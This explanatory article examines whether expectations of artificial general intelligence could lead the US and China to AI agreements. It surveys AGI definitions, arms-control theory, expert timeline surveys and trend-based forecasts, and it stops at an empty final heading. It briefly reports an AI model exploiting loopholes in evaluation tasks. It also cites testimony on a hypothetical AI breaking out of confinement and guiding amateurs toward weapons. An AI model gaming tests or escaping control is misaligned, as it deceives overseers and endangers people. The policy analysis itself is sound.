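# Artificial general intelligence as a driver of international AI agreements

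## What AGI is and how expecting it could lead to agreements

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Leading AI companies, most of them in the United States and China, are openly trying to build it. The two countries' governments treat each other as rivals. If both came to expect AGI, they might agree on limits, since an accident with AGI or a war over it would hurt them both. They might also race to build it, each afraid that the other would get there first. Which is more likely depends largely on what people mean by AGI and what kind of agreement they have in mind.

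### What counts as AGI

No definition of AGI is generally accepted, and those in use set very different standards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 charter that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each count for 10 per cent of the score, and a total of 100 per cent signifies AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

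The two tests can give different results. A system might do most paid office work but still lose marks because it cannot keep a musical beat, one of the skills on the psychologists' list. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their score does not directly predict automation. A finance ministry that hears "AGI within five years" would therefore need to know which test the forecaster meant.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a scale of AI performance that researchers at Google DeepMind use. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th, a "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar place AGI near the top of such a scale. Their definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the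 north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Many writers would call that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

The dispute over how to define AGI matters to diplomats because two governments would struggle to promise to stop short of a threshold that neither can recognise. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd of RAND, an American policy research institute, call that threshold unknown and potentially unknowable.

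Official terminology has also caused confusion. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September 2026 that President Donald Trump had signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Three days earlier, the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua used the term "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026), its account of the same talks. The American name is not evidence that the two sides discussed machines smarter than people.

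### Why governments care

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the US government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top one per cent of human programmers. Such a model might find and exploit vulnerabilities in an enemy's networks so well that its owner could win a cyber conflict with a first attack. Slower changes could matter as much, such as armies adopting AGI at scale, which might upset the balance between forces trying to hide and the sensors used to find them.

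The other attraction of AGI is money. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite an estimate that AI in general, without assuming AGI, could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), puts economic growth first among the ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. But CNAS cautions that a state gains power from AGI only if it can apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this will sometimes prove unworkable.

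One danger Mitre describes is that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" and take a non-expert through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. His example is a system with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its confinement and acts across computer networks.

Governments would not share these effects evenly. Military power is worth most to a state whose rival lacks it, and much of the new wealth would go to whoever deployed AGI first. A pathogen that an amateur built with AI help, or a system nobody could switch off, would probably harm other countries besides the one where it originated. Governments therefore have reason to develop AGI quickly for wealth and military power, but also to reach agreements because of the risks of misuse and loss of control.

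### What an agreement could be

Agreements differ widely in how much they require of the parties. A dialogue commits them only to talk. China and the United States agreed to hold one on the risks and benefits of AI during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. An incident channel gives officials a way to reach each other when something goes wrong, and the two governments agreed to set one up during the same visit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

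A shared rule of conduct goes further, because each party promises to do something or to refrain from it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, renounce germ weapons, though the treaty provides no standing inspectorate to check on them. A verified limit on development adds checks on compliance. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, visit civilian nuclear plants to confirm that nobody is diverting material to bombs. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that states accept these inspections because nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, and a look inside a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

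How much a government must believe about AGI before signing an agreement depends on the kind of agreement. A dialogue or a channel for communicating about incidents requires few concessions and is useful for the AI that already exists, so a government can accept either without expecting AGI at all. A limit on development requires a state to give up something it may badly want, and a government would probably not accept one if it thought AGI was remote or harmless.

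Rivals have long made such bargains, which are known as arms control. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), credits the most widely used definition to the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They wrote in 1961 that the relationship with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid war, spend less on preparing for it, and limit the violence if it comes. They can cooperate on these aims while remaining enemies in other respects.

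Arms control in this sense need not mean disarmament. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argued that measures against surprise attack fit within a national military policy and could make each side's retaliatory force more secure, so that neither felt pressed to strike early. *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a reference article, reports that most arms controllers wanted to strengthen nuclear deterrence and only occasionally sought to cut forces. Donald Brennan, a contemporary whom Krepon also quotes, held that a control measure should remove more danger than it introduces. That standard is hard to meet for AI, because an inspection that reassures a rival may also reveal valuable secrets.

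### Racing as a dilemma, or as a matter of trust

Whether rivals can cooperate depends on what each would gain by cheating. Two simple games from the theory of strategy capture the difference.

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can keep silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. The same model can describe two governments deciding whether to race to develop AI. Each prefers to speed up whether or not the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Exchanging promises achieves little here, because each government is as tempted to race after promising not to as it was before.

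In an assurance game, neither side gains by defecting if the other cooperates, but each may defect for fear that the other will. In the traditional illustration, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other stays, but a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare. Likewise, a government that would gladly hold back on AGI will race if it suspects its rival is racing. Talks and inspections can make a real difference here because the obstacle is each side's lack of confidence in the other.

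Abraham and colleagues built a model of two countries to find out which game describes the contest over AGI. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the advantage a country expects from racing while its rival holds back looks larger than the harm it thinks racing would bring on everyone. If the harm looks larger, they are in an assurance game, which the researchers call a coordination game. Even then, both governments can keep racing when they would prefer to stop, because a single racer is enough to expose both countries to the harm. A country that holds back alone therefore loses ground without becoming safer.

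The model also assumes that the two governments see the same risks and rewards, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may not. If Beijing feared loss of control but Washington thought mainly about winning, Beijing could not safely hold back, however strong its fear.

### From a forecast to a deal

The expectation of AGI can produce an agreement only if several things happen in sequence. Someone must forecast AGI, and a government must believe the forecast firmly enough to act. That belief must change what the government expects to gain from racing or restraint. Finally, the rivals must find a deal that each can verify and keep.

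Forecasts of AGI may be wrong, or too vague to plan around. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues alone expect very advanced AI at dates from 2027 to the mid-2030s, partly because they don't all mean the same thing by it.

A good forecast also has no effect if leaders ignore it. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that the real rate of progress matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe about it. Even a mistaken forecast can lead governments to move armies and change budgets if leaders accept it. An agreement also requires more than one government to be convinced, because a government that doubts AGI is coming has little reason to accept limits on it. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

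Believing that AGI is coming may also push leaders away from an agreement. A leader who thinks AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, has a strong motive to race. A leader who expects to lose the race may consider an attack, and Mueller discusses sabotage and missile strikes on a rival's AI facilities as ways of halting its progress. Another leader who expects AGI by the same date might focus on the risk of losing control of it and seek talks with rivals. Leaders with the same forecast can therefore respond differently, depending on what they think AGI would do and who would suffer from it.

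Abraham and colleagues hold that even when two governments both have incentives to make a deal, they will fail unless each can verify what the other is doing. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that this is possible for AI itself, because its military and civilian uses look so alike that any serious inspection would expose secrets. If they are right, verified limits are not feasible for now, but governments can still use dialogues and incident channels, which need hardly any verification.

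The parties to this debate are hard to sort into opposing sides. The Trump administration has set up a task force to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), while also talking to Beijing. Xi's government has agreed to those talks while continuing to develop AI. Executives from several of the largest companies building AI signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that calls for stronger internal controls and reviews of their models.

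Among the scholars in the Kreps collection, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the uncertain years before AGI arrives, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, by contrast sees speed as the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. James Fearon, a political scientist, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI and worries more about small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Vaynman and Volpe have given up on controlling AI itself, and propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Some critics reject the concept of AGI altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human cognition is meaningfully general. If so, human-level generality is a poor target for forecasts and an even poorer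 basis for treaty terms.

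## What surveys say about when AGI will arrive

Surveys since late 2025 of people who follow AI closely have produced dates for the arrival of AGI from about 2030 to the late 2050s. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI is improving. The rest comes from the survey designers' choices about whom to ask, what to count as AGI, how to word the question and how to combine the answers. A government that plans around one of these dates also relies on those choices, probably without knowing it.

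### How a survey produces a date

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading outlets for AI research. It wrote to about 20,000 of them in October 2023 and offered $50 for taking part. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15 per cent of those with a working email address. Prominent researchers, those with more than 1,000 citations, were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average person on the list.

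AI Impacts asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. It did not use the term AGI. Both groups had to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, because a single year would not show how unsure they were. Half named the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half were given dates and estimated the probabilities. For the question about tasks, those dates were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

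The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's three points to estimate the chance for any year in between. They used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable settings, and averaged the curves year by year. For example, if one person's curve stood at 10 per cent in 2040 and another's at 50 per cent, the average for that year was 30 per cent. The headline date was the year in which the average curve reached 50 per cent.

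In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047 for all tasks, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. For all occupations it was 2116, compared with 2164. Both dates moved more than a decade closer between the two surveys, so such results can go out of date quickly. The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest, although no results from a later round appear to have been published.

### Which choices move the date

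The gap between 2047 and 2116 is odd because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, therefore treated the questions about tasks and occupations as different wordings of the same question. The questions also differed in that people asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, while those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference looks large enough to account for 69 years.

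Answers also differed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability, even in the raw data before any curve-fitting. When AI Impacts asked for the year in which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, the median answer was 20 years away, or 2043. When it asked for the probability 20 years away, the median was 30 per cent, and it reached 50 per cent only at 40 years, or 2063. The same happened with occupations, where participants asked for the year of a 50 per cent chance gave a median of 70 years away, while those asked for the probability 50 years away gave a median of 10 per cent.

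AI Impacts combined the answers by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, which lets a confident minority raise the result in the early years. Most respondents thought it very unlikely that machines could do every occupation by 2040, but a few thought it likely, so the mean was well above the median. For distant years the effect reversed, because a minority of firm doubters lowered the mean. Adamczewski used the median instead and got a curve that starts later and then climbs faster.

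Some other ways of combining the answers failed. A few respondents gave enormous numbers of years, so the mean answer for a 50 per cent chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years. Averaging the odds gives more weight to extreme opinions, but many respondents answered 0 or 100 per cent, and a single such answer can fix the combined result at that extreme.

The choice of curve, by contrast, mattered little. A gamma curve cannot always pass through three points, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 per cent. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

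The 2023 answers give a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103 when the questions about tasks and occupations are weighted equally and medians replace means. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that merging the two questions was an improvement, and very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. The exercise is more useful for showing that the same answers can support 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on how an analyst treats them, than for settling on 2073.

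The respondents also disagreed widely, which a single median date does not show. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent.

Readers outside the field, including any officials who rely on news coverage, have mostly seen the earliest of the three dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for full automation. Six gave only the result for tasks (2047), one also gave the result for occupations (2116), and none gave only the result for occupations. The business news site PYMNTS also reported 2047 and not 2116 in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, which covered the survey's later publication in a journal.

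### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A more current source is the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since the summer of 2025. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project aims to use monthly surveys to track in numbers what experts and the public believe about AI. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurately forecasting short-term world events).

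The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to a repeated question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The institute returns to the same people, so it can tell whether they have changed their minds, whereas a shift in a survey that crowdsources new respondents each time might only reflect a different mix of people. Level 7 on the scale is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is comparable to electricity, and level 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

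The panel's forecast for AGI comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To meet the institute's threshold, a commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and then the likely year, assuming this would happen. The median expert put the probability at 80 per cent and the year at 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

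The 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, and the median expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will not. The overall chance by a given year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8, which gives 40 per cent by 2050.

| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
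| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore passes 50 per cent about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057.

This calculation is approximate, because the expert who gives the median probability may not be the one who gives the median year. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100, 80 and 30 per cent. If it does arrive by then, they put the chance of having it by 2050 at 80, 30 and 50 per cent respectively. Multiplying the two medians, 80 and 50 per cent, gives 40 per cent. But the panellists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 80, 24 and 15 per cent, with a median of 24. An exact figure would require multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

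The forecast is also about when panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it is built. Someone who thinks a qualifying system will appear in 2040 might still expect sceptics on the panel to hold out for several more years. A system that a company or government kept to itself would not meet the definition because it would not be commercially available, even though a secret system could be the kind that most worries a rival government.

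Small differences in wording complicate matters further. A footnote to the institute's article describes the threshold as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a harder test in that the system must beat the best people rather than the 90th percentile, but it does not require the system to cover every occupation or keep costs down, which makes it easier to meet.

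The requirement to cover every occupation probably explains part of the late date. In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, which is compatible with a few professions remaining unautomated for decades. The experts still expected AI to matter in the meantime, and 57.5 per cent of them expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public.

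### A dispute over the panel's questions

An earlier question to the panel drew public criticism in November 2025. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

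Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster may expect a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote and be almost certain of victory. Similarly, a panellist would have answered "30 per cent" whether nearly sure that 30 per cent of colleagues would choose a scenario or only guessing. The institute accepted the point and reworded the result in its report.

The critics also thought that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It had AI handling roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panellists who expected less had no lower option. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered slower outcomes. More scenarios would have lengthened the survey, and tired respondents give worse answers. This is a fair defence of the format,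 but calling that scenario "slow" may still have influenced what panellists considered normal.

The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion about vote shares because panellists directly estimate the probability that a majority will agree. The 80 per cent can therefore be read as a probability, but it still depends on how panellists expect their colleagues to judge a system none of them has seen.

### Groups that expect AGI sooner

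Several other groups have given much earlier dates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the expectations of 447 geostrategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries, whom the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed for its *Global Foresight 2036*.

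Users of the forecasting website Metaculus can enter a forecast at any time, and the site combines the forecasts into a running estimate. About 1,900 people have contributed to its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Source | When asked | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aylward and colleagues | November–December 2025 | AI matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task | 58% of respondents expect it by 2036 |
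| *Survey of AI safety leaders* | February 2026 | AI can fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | Median 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | Around 2057, by the calculation above |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median 2032 |
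| Metaculus | Late 2026 | An AI system passes a fixed set of tests | April 2030 |

Unlike the other results, the Atlantic Council's figure is the share of respondents who expect AGI by 2036, not the probability they assign to it. If every respondent had put the chance at 55 per cent, they might all have answered yes. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the council's technology programmes, did not share the majority's confidence. She doubted that training on more data with more computing power would necessarily lead to "true artificial thinking".

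Different thresholds explain some of the gap between the safety leaders and the expert panel. The safety leaders had to include physical jobs such as construction and hairdressing, which should have made their dates later. One of them said that a question about computer work alone would have made the date one to three years earlier. But they could ignore the hardest tenth of roles, while the panel had to count every desk job. The time that last tenth adds is hard to estimate, and it could be decades if AI struggles with a few professions.

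The Metaculus threshold has little to do with employment. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, lists the same criteria, including a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio in which judges try to tell the AI from a human. A system might pass such tests and still be too unreliable or expensive to replace most professionals, so an early date on Metaculus is compatible with a later one from the expert panel.

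The estimate on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question has also moved fast. In October 2025 it was October 2033, and about a year later it had moved up by more than three years. Such estimates are highly uncertain. At the end of October 2025, the estimate on a related question from Anthony (2020) was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045.

The safety leaders seem more certain than this because the middle half of their best guesses fall between 2031 and 2036, but each leader may be far less sure than that narrow spread implies. A reader commenting on the survey cited January 2026 forecasts for superintelligence by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known forecasters who consider an early arrival quite possible. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165.

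### Selection and incentives

A survey of AI safety leaders will tend to find early dates, even if each respondent is careful and honest, because people who think AGI is a century away seldom make a career of preparing for it. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who already considered the risks serious. Some readers also argued that the invitations favoured one intellectual circle within the field and left out many academics and some of the strongest critics. An organiser accepted that the invitations had this focus, but said the answers still showed a wide range of views.

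The national security survey has a similar weakness. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and referrals from participants, which they warn may have favoured people who already see AI as important. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey does not measure opinion in Beijing.

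The practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) each gave an early date, a best guess and a late date for AGI, representing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their expectations. According to the institute's summary, the median respondent was 90 per cent confident of AGI by 2040, whereas the expert panel's answers imply a chance of only a little over 20 per cent by that year. The practitioners also expected superintelligence about five years after AGI, although 20 of them thought it would never follow.

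Forecasting exercises that anyone can join may attract enthusiasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, invited the public to predict AI's progress during 2025. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given 2047 for something similar. They answered earlier, and their survey's definition also required the machines to be cheaper than humans, but neither difference seems enough to explain the whole 17-year gap.

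In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Company leaders may gain from such predictions, which can help a company raise money and recruit staff. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that these incentives were strong enough to make the leaders' statements weak evidence, and preferred forecasters and experts outside the companies.

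AI company leaders have inside knowledge, and their recent forecasts have been more accurate than sceptics expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters had been much too cautious. This is a reason not to dismiss the leaders' dates for AGI, though accuracy over 18 months is limited evidence about a threshold that may be years away. It also weakens the case for using superforecasters as the neutral standard for correcting other forecasts.

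### Early chances and median dates

The surveys differ less on when AGI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving than on their median dates. The safety leaders' median date is about 24 years earlier than the one implied by the expert panel. Among the 48 safety leaders who also gave a year for a 25 per cent chance, the median answer was 2030. The panel's figures imply a 25 per cent chance by about 2042, a gap of about 12 years.

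For a government worried about a rival, this earlier part of the forecast may matter more than the median. States routinely prepare for attacks and epidemics they consider unlikely, because being unprepared would do so much harm. Even the panel's cautious figures imply a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, when many weapons now in service will still be in use.

The safety leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk of human extinction or permanent loss of power, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

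## How trends and models are used to forecast AGI

Forecasters can also estimate a date for AGI from measurements instead of people's opinions. The simplest method is to extend a trend in what AI can do until it reaches a chosen level. More complex models estimate how much computing power AGI would need, or how much AI will speed up AI research. All of these methods still require some judgement, because someone has to decide which measured level would count as AGI.

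### Extending the time-horizon trend

The trend that forecasters cite most often comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task that the AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is defined as the time a skilled human needs, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the AI's chance of success at each task length, which falls from near 100 per cent for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. The 50 per cent horizon is the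 task length at which the AI has a 50 per cent chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, because an AI succeeds that often only on easier tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

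METR finds the trend by comparing the horizons of successive models with their release dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which used more long tasks, found a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

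A forecaster then needs only a starting point and a target. In May 2026 METR reported an 80 per cent horizon of about 3.1 hours. A target of eight hours is about 2.6 times as long, or about 1.4 doublings away. At 89 days per doubling, AI would reach that target in about 122 days, in early September 2026. At 196 days per doubling, it would take 268 days, until the end of January 2027. The same calculation gives dates for longer tasks.

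| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date at 89 days per doubling | Date at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 1.4 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | October 2027 | June 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2028 | May 2031 |

The choice of doubling time makes a difference of about five months for a working day and nearly three years for a working year.

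METR's newest measurement supports the faster rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon chart in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, would put the eight-hour mark in early October 2026. The working-week figure probably refers to 50 per cent success, so it does not prove that AI had passed eight hours at 80 per cent. Even so, the median forecast of 2030 for that mark from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel now looks too cautious.

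### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, including those for tasks that no human had finished. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift a projected date by 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half to eight months at the two rates above.

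Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. Cheating can affect the estimates even more than timing does. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in some tasks, and its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

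The same proportional increase in task length may not always reflect the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are nearly all of similar difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models progressed through the easier range between 2023 and 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years may have exaggerated how quickly AI was improving.

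The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An Epoch AI analysis of September 2026 found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which had risen to 169. At about 14 points a year, a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

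The index is a good way to see whether progress is speeding up, but index scores alone cannot predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what score AGI would get. Some forecasters convert the scores into time horizons to get around this, but their dates are then affected by the weaknesses of METR's tasks.

### Estimating the compute AGI would need

Before time horizons existed, the best-known forecasts started from compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used "biological anchors" to guess how much calculation it would take to train such a system. The lowest anchor, about 10²⁴ operations, was the amount of calculation a human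 brain performs on the way to adulthood. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was the amount performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. The anchors in between were estimates of the calculation needed to train an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain.

Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible each seemed, which gave a probability for each possible compute requirement. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford each year as budgets grew, chips became cheaper and better algorithms got more out of each chip. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was the chance that a developer could afford the required compute by then. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

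Exponential growth makes this method less sensitive to the choice of anchor than the anchors' enormous range suggests. If affordable compute grew tenfold every two years, a requirement 1,000 times higher would delay the date by only six years. A more basic problem is that engineers might need far less computation than evolution did, or might have enough compute but lack something else they need, such as suitable data.

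In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed the approach with a model in which AI takes over research tasks gradually, so progress can speed up well before AI can do everything. More recent models also rely less on biology, since forecasters can now use several years of measurements of what AI systems do.

### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a model of this kind at the end of 2025. Its inputs include compute for training and for experiments, the number of human researchers, and METR's time-horizon trend, which helps estimate when AI could do all the programming at a leading AI company. In the model, as AI does more of the work, researchers find better algorithms sooner, and these produce more capable AI, which speeds up the research again. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified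 version by a METR researcher, which forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research.

Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates if AI adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, but otherwise the speed-up fades.

The forecast date probably depends most on whether each doubling of the time horizon is assumed to take less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 110 days, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to a working year in about 1,030 days if every later doubling took as long, and in about 690 days if each took 10 per cent less time than the one before. In the second case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 1,100 days, so the horizon would mathematically become infinite in about three years.

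*AI 2027* described a trend that kept speeding up. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date. Doubling times have shortened since then, but a few years of noisy results fit either a new steady rate or continuing acceleration.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

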